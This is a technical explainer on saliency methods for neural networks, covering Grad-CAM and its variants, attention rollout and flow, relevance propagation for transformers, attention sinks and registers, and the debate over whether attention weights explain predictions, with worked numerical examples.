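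Text has no baseline as obvious as the black image used for pictures. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* uses an embedding of zeros, on the grounds that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms. No word has this embedding, so the network was not trained on it or on most of the points on the line between it and a real sentence.

These maps can show which words influence a network's prediction. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" applied Integrated Gradients to a network that classifies questions by the type of answer they call for. The maps highlighted "how many" in questions that ask for a number, which matches handwritten rules. They also highlighted "total number", which suggested a new rule. For "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?", the network correctly predicted a yes-or-no answer, but the map also highlighted "charles",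 which is irrelevant to the answer type.

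## How does Grad-CAM combine neuron activations with gradients?

Pixel-level gradients are noisy, and the maps they produce can look similar whichever class the user chooses. Gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Grad-CAM) instead stops the backward pass at one of the later layers of a convolutional network. It combines the gradients there with the layer's activations into a coarse map, which software enlarges and lays over the photograph.

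### Why a late layer

A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights that slides over its input, and the activations it computes make up its feature map, or channel. In the first layer, each activation depends on a few neighbouring pixels, so the filters respond to simple patterns such as edges. Filters in the next layer combine several neighbouring activations from the first, and pooling layers shrink the feature maps. An activation deep in the network therefore depends on a large area of the image and can respond to part of an object, such as an ear or a wheel. Its position in the feature map still corresponds roughly to a place in the image.

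Many networks end in fully connected layers, where this correspondence disappears because every neuron draws on all positions. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) therefore expected the last convolutional layer to offer the best compromise between meaning and location. They made maps for "tiger cat" at different layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet, an older image network, and the maps located the cat progressively worse at earlier layers.

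### Class activation mapping

Grad-CAM generalises an earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, devised for networks with a particular ending. After the last convolutional layer, global average pooling reduces each feature map to its average, and a single layer of weights turns the averages into class scores. Averages and sums differ only by a constant factor, so the paper uses sums and writes the score for a class as

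S = Σₖ wₖ · Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

Here Aₖ(i, j) is the activation of channel k at position (i, j), and wₖ is the weight that connects channel k to the class. The bias is zero. Changing the order of the sums gives

S = Σᵢⱼ M(i, j), where M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(i, j)

M is the class activation map. Its values add up to the class score, so each value is the contribution of one position.

Suppose the last layer has two channels on a 2×2 grid. The activations are A₁ = [4, 0; 0, 0] and A₂ = [0, 0; 2, 2], and the weights are 0.5 and −0.25. The activations in each channel add up to 4, so the score is 0.5 × 4 − 0.25 × 4 = 1. The map is [2, 0; −0.5, −0.5], which also adds up to 1.

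The maps differ clearly between classes. In one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part. Zhou and colleagues also used the maps to draw boxes around objects, as Simonyan and colleagues had done with gradients. In the 2014 ImageNet localisation challenge, their best network, again trained only on class labels, had an error rate of 42.9%, compared with 46.4% for the plain gradient. A more elaborate rule for choosing boxes lowered the error rate to 37.1%, close to the 34.2% of an AlexNet trained on object locations.

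But few networks of the time ended in the layers that CAM requires. To apply CAM to the others, Zhou and colleagues removed their final layers, added pooling and retrained them on 1.3 million photographs. This usually lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points.

### Grad-CAM step by step

Grad-CAM needs no retraining, because it computes the channel weights from gradients instead of reading them off the last layer:

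1. Choose a class and a convolutional layer, usually the last.
2. Run the network on the image and keep the layer's feature maps Aₖ.
3. Run backpropagation from the class score S to that layer. This gives a gradient ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j) for every channel and position.
4. Average each channel's gradients over the Z positions of the grid to get one weight per channel: αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j).
5. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results.
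6. Replace negative values with zero.
7. Enlarge the map to the size of the image and rescale it for display.

Steps 5 and 6 compute L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ). A channel needs both a non-zero weight and some activation to affect the map. Its weight is close to zero if its pattern is irrelevant to the class, even if it responds strongly, and its activations are close to zero if the pattern is absent from the photograph.

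In the 2×2 example, if the average gradients are 0.5 and −0.25, the weighted sum is [2, 0; −0.5, −0.5]. Setting the negatives to zero gives [2, 0; 0, 0], which has a single bright cell at the top left. In a network with the final layers CAM requires, each channel's average gradient equals its weight wₖ up to a constant factor, so Grad-CAM produces the same map as CAM up to that factor, except that it removes the negative values.

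Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because those positions probably belong to other classes. In their 2016 tests, keeping the negative values raised the localisation error from 59.65% to 74.98%. This supports dropping them when drawing boxes around objects, but it doesn't show that they describe the network inaccurately. A user can display them by reversing the sign of the gradients, which turns the example's map into [0, 0; 0.5, 0.5] and marks the regions whose removal would raise the score.

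Grad-CAM can start from any output that has a gradient. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a network that answers questions about photographs, and asked it for the colour of a fire hydrant. The map for the answer "red" marked the hydrant's red lower part, and the map for "yellow" marked its yellow cap.

Even a coarse map can expose a fault in a network. The same paper describes a network trained to distinguish doctors from nurses using images from a search engine. The maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers balanced the images by gender, accuracy on a fairer test set rose from 82% to 90%.

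### What averaging the gradients hides

Step 4 applies a single weight to each channel at every position, although the channel's effect on the score may vary across the grid. If the gradients for A₁ in the 2×2 example were [−1, 1; 1, 1], their average would still be 0.5, and Grad-CAM would produce the same map as before. But the only active position in A₁ has the negative gradient. The other three positions have zero activation and contribute nothing to the score, yet their gradients make the weight positive.

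Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, remove this fault by skipping the average. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

H(i, j) = Σₖ Aₖ(i, j) · ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

The table shows both methods before they drop negative values, with a gradient of −0.25 at every position of A₂.

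| Position | A₁ | Gradient for A₁ | A₂ | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | −1 | 0 | 2 | −4 |
| Top right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Grad-CAM marks the top left as the only evidence for the class, but the element-wise product shows that the activation there lowers the score by 4.

The effect of averaging the gradients depends on the network's last layers. If a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, the score is a weighted sum of the activations, and HiResCAM's values are the terms of that sum. HiResCAM is gradient times input applied to the feature maps, and saturation can't distort the result because everything after them is linear. ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet, three common families of image networks, pool each channel before their one fully connected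 layer. Every position in a channel then has the same gradient, so averaging changes nothing, and CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps at the last convolutional layer. For networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, Draelos and Carin offer no guarantee for either Grad-CAM or HiResCAM.

To see whether the fault occurs in trained networks, they altered a ResNet and a DenseNet to end in one fully connected layer without pooling. Grad-CAM's maps differed from the exact contributions for all 20 classes of photograph, while HiResCAM's matched them exactly, as the proof requires. They then showed 250 pairs of maps to crowd workers. For most classes, the workers judged Grad-CAM's highlights to be larger, smoother and more focused on the labelled object, which often made the less faithful map the more plausible one. For dogs, workers chose the Grad-CAM highlight as bigger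 in 71% of answers and the HiResCAM highlight in 14%.

Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. Draelos and Carin argue that such overlap should never count as evidence that an explanation is correct, because a network may recognise a train by its tracks. In chest scans, HiResCAM's maps for two lung abnormalities highlighted the lungs, whereas Grad-CAM's maps for the same network and scans highlighted the heart and the body wall.

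The guarantee for HiResCAM covers cells of the last feature maps, not image pixels. Zhang and Günther (2026) point out in *FAME* that enlarging any map of this kind assumes each cell depends only on the part of the image directly beneath it. A cell usually depends on a wider area, so a bright patch can be caused by something beside it.

### What the finished map leaves out

**Resolution.** The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has a 14×14 grid, so the Grad-CAM map for a 224×224-pixel photograph has 196 values, each covering a 16×16-pixel square. On a 7×7 grid, each value covers 32×32 pixels. Enlarging the map usually blends neighbouring values, which creates smooth outlines but adds no information about the network. Selvaraju and colleagues give the example of bicycles that the map missed, probably because their frames were too thin for the grid. Their Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying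 the enlarged map by a guided-backpropagation map, pixel by pixel.

After Grad-CAM drops negative values, the map no longer adds up to the score. The first version of the 2×2 example had a score of 1, but its finished map adds up to 2. If A₂ had been zero everywhere, the score would have been 2 and the map would have been the same.

The map also does not show whether the network predicted the class. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" still marked the two animals. The paper presents this as robustness to manipulation, but someone who saw only the maps would not know that the network had assigned almost no probability to either class.

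Grad-CAM loses **the identity of the channels** in step 5, when it adds them together. A value of 2 could come from one channel contributing 2, ten contributing 0.2 each, or two contributing 5 and −3. If the map covers a dog's head, the network may have responded to the ears, the fur or a collar. Two photographs with similar maps may have activated quite different channels. The list of contributing channels may sometimes be short, since *CASE* (2025) found fewer than 20 active channels per class in the last convolutional layer of DenseNet-201. Methods that keep channels in separate groups retain some information about which ones contributed.

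### Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and LayerCAM

*Grad-CAM++* (2017) computes channel weights from positive gradients only, and gives some positions more weight than others. It aims to cover several instances of an object in one photograph. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) argues that this formula adds little to simply averaging the positive gradients, which some software already does under the name Grad-CAM. In the altered 2×2 example, averaging the positive gradients raises A₁'s weight to 0.75 and the top-left value to 3, even further from −4.

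*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) weights channels without using gradients. It enlarges each feature map, uses it as a mask over the photograph and runs the network on the masked image. The resulting class score becomes the channel's weight. This avoids noisy and saturated gradients, but may take a separate run for every channel, and a layer can have hundreds. Each channel still has one weight for the whole grid, so Score-CAM can't represent a channel that supports the class in one place and counts against it in another.

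*MetaCAM* (2023) describes LayerCAM as using a separate gradient for each position, like HiResCAM, but setting negative gradients to zero before multiplying. In the altered example, the top left therefore becomes 0 instead of −4. LayerCAM is mainly meant to show finer detail. It can produce usable maps from earlier layers, which have finer grids, and users can merge these with maps from the last layer.

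### Variants and use in 2025 and 2026

*One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) still describes CAM and its descendants as the dominant family of saliency methods for images. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers that propose or analyse such methods. Many of the methods adjust the channel weights. For example, ShapleyCAM uses a game-theoretic argument to derive the weights from gradients and second derivatives, and SSG-CAM smooths second-order gradients and searches for the best layers to merge.

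Finer-CAM keeps the weighting rule but applies it to the difference between the scores of two similar classes, to answer questions such as "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?" In tests on bird species and car models, it located the relevant parts better than the same methods applied to a single class score, although it works best when the second class looks similar. GFR-CAM splits the map into several components, so that a second object or part can appear separately. Eshghi and colleagues found no weighting rule that combined faithfulness, fine resolution and low computing requirements, but they could compare few methods directly because the papers test them in different ways.

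Other researchers build on the weighted sum itself. *CE-FAM* (2025) uses it to make maps for concepts instead of classes. *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026) describes a network that reserves a set of final feature maps for each class. Averaging the maps in a set gives the Grad-CAM map for that class without a backward pass.

Plain Grad-CAM remains in wide use. *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?* (2026) applies it to detectors of faked images, and *Data-Efficient and Interpretable Classification of Circulating Tumor Cell Phenotypes in Microfluidic Devices* (2026) reports successful uses on time series, including demand forecasts. To test Grad-CAM on a network that recognises Bangla sign language, *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) deleted pixels from 200 test images in the order of their Grad-CAM values. The probability of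 the predicted class fell about 2.6 times as fast as with random deletion, which is a weak baseline. Grad-CAM also beat Grad-CAM++ on every measure in the comparison, so newer variants are not always better.

Researchers also apply Grad-CAM to vision transformers, which cut a photograph into patches and process each patch as a token. These networks have no convolutional feature maps, so the user must decide which internal values to treat as channels, which gradients to use and how to arrange the results on a grid. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts well over 100 plausible combinations for one standard network. For one photograph of a terrier, some of the maps marked the dog, some marked its surroundings and some looked almost inverted. Certain maps from the final layer were nearly blank, because the classifier uses only one special token from that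 layer and the patch tokens no longer affect the score.

Of the 175 papers that Wall and colleagues examined, 101 cited only versions of Grad-CAM designed for convolutional networks. Just 26 justified their adaptation or cited earlier work that applied the method to transformers. When researchers report only that they used Grad-CAM on a vision transformer, readers can't tell which of these maps they are looking at, or whether it was chosen because it looked convincing.

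## How are attention maps made, and where do gradients enter?

In each layer of a transformer, every token draws on the other tokens in proportions called attention weights. These weights look like a saliency map, and software can overlay them on a sentence or photograph with almost no further calculation. Users can add gradients to estimate which tokens mattered for a particular class.

### Inside an attention head

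A token enters a layer as a vector, a list of numbers that starts out as the token's embedding. An attention head multiplies this vector by three learned matrices to make a query, a key and a value. To update token i, the head compares its query qᵢ with the key kⱼ of every token j, by multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. It divides each result by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query, and softmax turns the results into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

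αᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d)

The head's output for token i is the weighted sum Σⱼ αᵢⱼ·vⱼ, where the weights αᵢⱼ are computed from the queries and keys, and the value vⱼ contains the information the head can use from token j. Suppose a query's scaled products with two keys are 0 and 2.2. Their exponentials are 1 and about 9, so the weights are 0.1 and 0.9, and the output is 0.1·v₁ + 0.9·v₂.

Each layer runs several heads side by side, each with its own matrices. The standard version of BERT, an early language model, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so one sentence produces 144 tables of attention weights. Vision transformers work the same way on image patches. In the usual design, described in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025), the network turns each patch into a vector, adds a code for its position and puts an extra classification token in front. The classifier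 at the end reads only that token.

A raw attention map for an image shows the classification token's attention weight on each patch, usually in the last layer and often averaged over that layer's heads. These weights come from the forward pass, so the map requires no gradient. The map also doesn't depend on a chosen class, so for a photograph of a cat and a dog, it is the same whichever animal the user asks about.

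### Why one layer's weights do not reach the input

An attention weight in the last layer refers to a position, but the vector at that position no longer represents a single word or patch, because earlier layers have mixed other tokens into it. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb must agree with "key". They measured each word's importance by blanking it out and recording the change in the predicted probability, then compared the resulting ranking with the classification token's attention weights. The rank correlation was 0.69 for the first layer, but between −0.11 and 0.29 for the other five.

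A residual connection also lets information bypass attention by adding the vector that entered the layer to the output of the heads, so a token can keep most of its own content even if the heads give it no weight. A second set of neurons, the feed-forward network, then transforms each token separately, and the attention weights don't reflect that step.

Even within one head, a token with a large attention weight may contribute little to the output, because the head multiplies each weight by a vector, and that vector may be short. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) rewrites the head's output as a sum of terms αᵢⱼ·f(xⱼ), where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight and f(xⱼ) is token j's value vector multiplied by the head's output matrix. The paper uses the length of each term in place of the weight. For example, if two tokens have weights of 0.1 and 0.9 and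 vectors of lengths 5 and 0.2, their terms have lengths of 0.5 and 0.18, so the token with the smaller weight has the longer term.

In BERT, these vectors tended to be longer for rarer words (a rank correlation of 0.75), while the attention weights were barely related to rarity (0.06). BERT thus reduces the influence of common words mainly through their values, which an attention map doesn't show. In a German-to-English translation system, the corrected weights also matched source words with their translations more accurately than the raw weights did. The correction still ignores direction, so two long vectors that point in opposite directions both receive a high score even though they cancel out in the sum.

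### Rollout and flow

Attention rollout, from Abnar and Zuidema, traces the weights back through all the layers. It averages each layer's heads, and then averages the resulting table W with the identity matrix I, which stands for the residual connection:

A = 0.5·W + 0.5·I

Multiplying the matrices from the last layer down to the first gives a share for each input token. That share is a sum over every route through the network that leads to the token, where each route contributes the product of the shares along it.

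The following made-up case has two tokens and two layers. Each row lists the shares that one position takes from positions 1 and 2.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, position 1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| Attention weights, position 2 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Averaged with the identity, position 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| Averaged with the identity, position 2 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.25, 0.75 |

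In the last layer's raw map, position 1 gives 0.9 of its attention to token 2. Rollout assigns 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.63 to input token 1 and 0.37 to input token 2. Most of the difference comes from mixing in the first layer, where position 2 gave 60% of its attention to token 1, so attending to position 2 later largely means attending to token 1. Without the identity matrix, token 1 would still receive 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.62.

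Rollout assumes an equal split between attention and the residual connection. If the heads supplied a tenth of each update instead of half, the same calculation would give token 1 a share of 0.90. Rollout also ignores the values and the feed-forward networks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout's numbers as a description of propagation through attention, which may differ from how the network's internal vectors change.

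Attention flow replaces the product with a maximum-flow calculation, which treats the shares as the capacities of pipes. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, the flow from position 1 to input token 1 is 0.55 through the first position plus 0.3 through the second, a total of 0.85. The flow to input token 2 is 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55. The two totals add up to more than 1 because the method calculates each token's flow separately, so both calculations can use the same capacity. The method is also slow, since its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens.

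On the verb task, raw attention at the last layer had a correlation of 0.29 with the blanking test, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The first layer's raw weights did almost as well, at 0.69. For a pre-trained model that classified film reviews, all three methods correlated poorly with the size of the gradients (0.09, 0.13 and 0.14).

More recent evidence for rollout is no stronger. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested maps for a transformer that classified breast scans as malignant, benign or lesion-free. They removed patches in order of their map values and tracked the model's confidence, so a lower average confidence meant a better map. Last-layer attention scored 0.407, rollout 0.413 and a random order 0.512.

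Abnar and Zuidema warn of a further bias in models that generate text. In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first tokens receive attention from all later ones. They recommend correcting for this before using either method on such a model.

### Multiplying attention by its gradient

Rollout, like raw attention, produces the same map for every class, so it can't separate evidence for "cat" from evidence for "dog". *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) still describes it as a useful direct readout of how patches feed the classification token.

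The gradient of a class score with respect to an attention weight supplies the missing link. It measures how fast the score would rise if the head mixed in more of a token's value, and therefore depends on the value itself, on the later layers and on the class. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, multiply this gradient by the weight's relevance, which they obtain from a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). In *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021), they extended the approach to networks that combine images with text, and replaced the relevance with the attention weight itself:

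Ā = average over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

Here A is a head's table of attention weights and ∇A is the table of their gradients. The symbol ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and the plus sign sets negative products to zero. The method then adds the identity matrix to each layer's Ā and multiplies the layers together, as rollout does.

Suppose the classification token gives two patches weights of 0.1 and 0.9, and the gradients for "cat" are 3 and −1. The products are 0.3 and −0.9. The method drops negative products, so the "cat" map marks only the first patch, despite its small weight, and doesn't show that the second counts strongly against "cat". If the gradients for "dog" are −1 and 2, the products are −0.1 and 1.8, and the "dog" map marks only the second patch. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) criticise the method because it can't show opposing evidence.

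Chefer and colleagues tested the relevance version in 2020 on a standard vision transformer. They deleted pixels in order from most to least highlighted and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. They also measured how much the maps overlapped with outlines of the objects, which tests localisation more than faithfulness.

| Map | Area under the accuracy curve (%) | Overlap with outlines (%) |
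|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 24.0 | 46.4 |
| Rollout | 20.1 | 55.4 |
| Gradient times relevance, all layers | 17.0 | 62.0 |
| Gradient times relevance, last layer only | 18.0 | 59.9 |
| Attention times relevance, all layers | 18.2 | 59.9 |

The last layer alone gave better results than rollout, so combining the layers contributed only a small part of the improvement. In photographs with two objects, the new maps also changed with the class, while most of the other methods produced almost the same map for both classes.

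The breast-scan study gives a reason for caution about such comparisons. Rollout weighted by gradients scored 0.336, against 0.413 for plain rollout, where lower is better. But when Poolpol and colleagues averaged the gradient-weighted maps over the three classes, the score worsened to 0.409. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from knowing which class to explain. However, the averaged maps also used absolute gradients, whereas the originals dropped negative ones, so averaging was not the only change. The classifier was also right only 57% of the time.

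### Relevance rules for attention

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes a class score layer by layer. Attention makes this difficult because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If a network computes 3 × 2 = 6, gradient times input assigns 6 to each factor, for a total of 12 instead of 6. Residual connections can produce very large relevances. If a layer adds 1,000 and −999 to get 1, the two terms receive relevances of 1,000 and −999, which still add up to 1 but can overwhelm the other relevances. Chefer and colleagues handle both problems by rescaling the relevances after each such multiplication or addition.

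In 2022, Ali and colleagues proposed another solution, which treats the attention weights as constants so that no relevance passes back through the softmax. Relevance then reaches the input only through the values, and the queries and keys get no relevance for their part in determining which tokens the head attends to.

AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, keeps that route open. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) describes the backward pass through a head as crossing two products and one softmax. At each product, AttnLRP gives half the relevance to each factor, so the total stays the same. For the softmax it uses

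relevance of xᵢ = xᵢ · (Rᵢ − sᵢ · Σⱼ Rⱼ)

where xᵢ is the scaled product of query and key, sᵢ is the resulting attention weight and Rᵢ is the relevance that has arrived at that weight. Take the weights 0.1 and 0.9 again, from inputs of 0 and 2.2. If their relevances are 0.2 and 1.8, both brackets are zero. Each token was worth the same per unit of attention, so it made no difference how the head divided its weight. If the relevances are 1 and 1, the second input receives 2.2 × (1 − 0.9 × 2) = −1.76. The close match between the query and the second key lowered the score, because it drew weight away from a more useful token. Relevance does not add up exactly at this step, and a constant term absorbs the difference.

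Activation functions that act on one number at a time pass relevance back unchanged. In vision transformers, Achtibat and colleagues add another LRP rule for the linear layers to suppress noise that they did not see in language models. They reported in 2024 that AttnLRP was more faithful than other methods on vision transformers and on the language models Llama 2, Mixtral and Flan-T5, and that it took about as much computation as one backward pass.

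AttnLRP also assigns relevance to neurons inside the network, including those in the feed-forward layers, which attention maps leave out. In one example, a language model completed "Ice bears live in the" with "Arctic". Achtibat and colleagues changed the answer to "Desert" or "Candy Store" by switching off the "Arctic" neuron and activating the one for the new answer.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists rollout and relevance propagation as the two standard attribution methods for transformers, but the rules for relevance propagation are still in dispute. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) proves that AttnLRP's rule for products violates implementation invariance, the requirement that networks computing the same function get the same attributions. For example, if a network computes abc as (ab)c, then c gets half the relevance and a gets a quarter,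 but if it computes the same product as a(bc), then a gets half.

*Revisiting LRP* argues that LRP methods for transformers had ignored positional encodings. Some relevance belongs to a token's position rather than its identity, and that relevance is lost without a rule for the encodings. Each new architecture may also need new rules, so *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) defines them for basic operations, such as addition and multiplication, instead of for whole types of layer.

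### Attention sinks and registers

Softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1, even when no token is useful. BERT often puts large weights on punctuation and on the separator, a token that marks the end of a passage. Clark and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a head does this to have no effect. Kobayashi and colleagues found evidence for this. The separator's vectors tended to be short where its weights were large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the separator added little to the head's output.

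Attention sinks are tokens that draw excessive attention. They look bright in a raw map even though they may contribute almost nothing, and rollout counts them as major sources of information because it uses only the attention weights. Multiplying each weight by its gradient reduces this error. If a token's value vector is close to zero, attending to it more barely changes the score, so the gradient is also small.

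Attention maps from vision transformers often show bright spots on empty sky or plain walls. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues traced these spots to a few patch tokens whose vectors were roughly ten times as long as those of other tokens (*Vision Transformers Need Registers*, 2023). In DINOv2, a large network trained without labels, about 2% of tokens had such long vectors. These tokens appeared only in the larger versions of the network, on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, and emerged around the 15th of 40 layers.

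These outlier tokens had lost much of the information about their own patch. A simple classifier could recover a normal token's position 41.7% of the time, but an outlier's only 22.8%. Yet a single outlier was enough to identify the model of an aircraft with 79.1% accuracy, compared with 17.1% for a normal token. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the network reuses redundant patches to store information about the whole image. An attention map can therefore mislead, because it displays each token's weight over the original patch. A bright spot on the sky may correctly show that the classification token uses that position, even though the information there comes from the aircraft.

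They fixed this by adding a few extra tokens, called registers, which belong to no patch and which the network discards at the end. Training with registers removed the outliers from the patches and made the attention maps smooth. One register was enough, though they used four. With DINOv2, the score of an object-finding method that relies on the network's internal features rose from 35.3 to 55.4 on one set of photographs, but with OpenCLIP it fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1. Since registers have no place in the photograph, the cleaner map also leaves out any attention from the classification token to them.

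To avoid the expense of retraining a large network, *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) identifies the neurons that create the outliers and edits their activations while the network runs, which imitates registers in a finished model. Studies define outliers differently. Darcet and colleagues chose a fixed length cutoff by eye for DINOv2, whereas *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) takes the longest 2% of tokens in each model. A percentage cutoff always selects some tokens, so it can't show by itself that a model has an outlier problem.

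Jeanneret and colleagues go further and stop patches from attending to one another. In their Hindered Transformer, only the classification token gathers information through attention, and it skips the feed-forward networks. The class score is then a sum of contributions from the patches, which can be drawn as a map without rollout or gradients. The model loses some accuracy compared with an ordinary vision transformer.

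## Do attention weights explain a prediction?

In 2019, several groups of researchers tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions and came to conflicting conclusions. The weights can seem like an explanation because the model uses them to compute the prediction. Most of the groups studied text classifiers simpler than a transformer. In these classifiers, a recurrent network processes the text and produces a vector for each word, called its hidden state hᵢ. A single attention layer gives each hidden state a weight αᵢ, and the output depends on the weighted sum Σᵢ αᵢ·hᵢ. Each text therefore has one set of weights, which software can display over the words.

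### Weak agreement and interchangeable weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) expected attention weights that faithfully explain a prediction to agree with other measures of a word's importance. They also expected very different weights to lead to a different prediction. They tested both expectations on tasks such as judging film reviews, sorting news articles by topic, finding diagnoses in hospital discharge summaries and answering questions about a text.

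"Attention is not Explanation" ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when each word was left out (leave-one-out). It compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Across the tasks, the average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 between attention and gradients, and from 0.05 to 0.44 between attention and leave-one-out. On nearly every task, gradients and leave-one-out agreed better with each other than with attention.

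When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately, the agreement between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspect that agreement is lower with the recurrent network because every word can influence every hidden state, while a heatmap shows each state's weight over a single word.

They then kept the hidden states fixed and searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference as a divergence, from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights on entirely different words. For many texts, the divergence came close to the maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 both times. Shuffling that review's weights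 typically changed the output by only 0.006. Summaries of patients with diabetes were an exception. A few words in them are strong evidence of the disease, and moving attention away from those words changed the prediction.

Alternative weights are easy to find because many sets of weights give the same score. In a yes-or-no classifier of this kind, the score is Σᵢ αᵢ·sᵢ plus a constant, where sᵢ is what hidden state i would contribute if it had all the weight. In a made-up example where three words have s = (2, 2, −1), the weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) both give a sum of 1.7. The film reviews had 179 words on average, and the weights for a review of that length have to satisfy only two equations, one for the score and one that makes them add up to 1. That leaves 177 independent ways to change the weights without changing the output, as long as none becomes negative.

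Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a lower standard by checking only whether the weights rank the hidden states correctly, regardless of which words each state contains information about. Their classifiers sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings. The researchers removed a hidden state by setting its weight to zero, rescaled the other weights to add up to 1, and recorded whether the predicted class changed.

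In tests of classifiers that attend to whole sentences, removing the sentence with the largest weight changed the decision, while removing a random sentence did not, in 7.6% to 12.2% of documents. Only removing the random sentence changed the decision in fewer than 3%, so the largest weight carries some information. But in 84% to 90% of documents, neither removal changed the decision. This may be partly because several sentences in a document point to the same class.

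Serrano and Smith also removed hidden states one at a time, in ranked order, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They ranked the states by attention weight and by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In every classifier that mixed words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking did. Ranking by the product of weight and gradient often did slightly better still. In classifiers without such mixing, attention did about as well as the gradient or better, which fits Jain and Wallace's suspicion about the recurrent network.

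### The reply from Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (*Attention is not not Explanation*, 2019) found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. The attention layer computes its weights from the hidden states, and training adjusts both together. Weights substituted by hand do not come from any trained model. Jain and Wallace also searched for alternative weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that one model could produce them all. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that a second set of weights doesn't make the first wrong, since attention may provide *an* explanation without providing the only one.

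They proposed four tests and ran them on recurrent classifiers for yes-or-no tasks. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right (1 is perfect).

Wiegreffe and Pinter fixed all the attention weights to be equal and retrained the classifier. On the two news tasks, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They dropped these tasks because attention weights cannot explain much when the classifier hardly needs the attention layer.

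"Attention is not not Explanation" compares eight copies of each classifier, trained from different random starting values. For short film reviews, the copies produced similar attention weights. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied widely between copies, so the alternative weights found for those patients are less surprising.

In one test, researchers transferred attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately, then trained it with those weights frozen. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help this model.

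**Adversarial training.** Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second classifier to imitate the first one's predictions while producing different attention weights. For each text, the training loss was the difference between the two predictions minus λ times the difference between the two sets of weights, where λ sets the balance. On all four remaining tasks, this gave classifiers about as accurate as the originals, with an average divergence of 0.4 to 0.5 between the two sets of weights. A real model can therefore produce alternative weights. However, they found that searching for weights separately for each text had considerably exaggerated how freely the weights can vary.

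The table shows F1 scores for the recurrent classifier and for the simpler model with different frozen weights.

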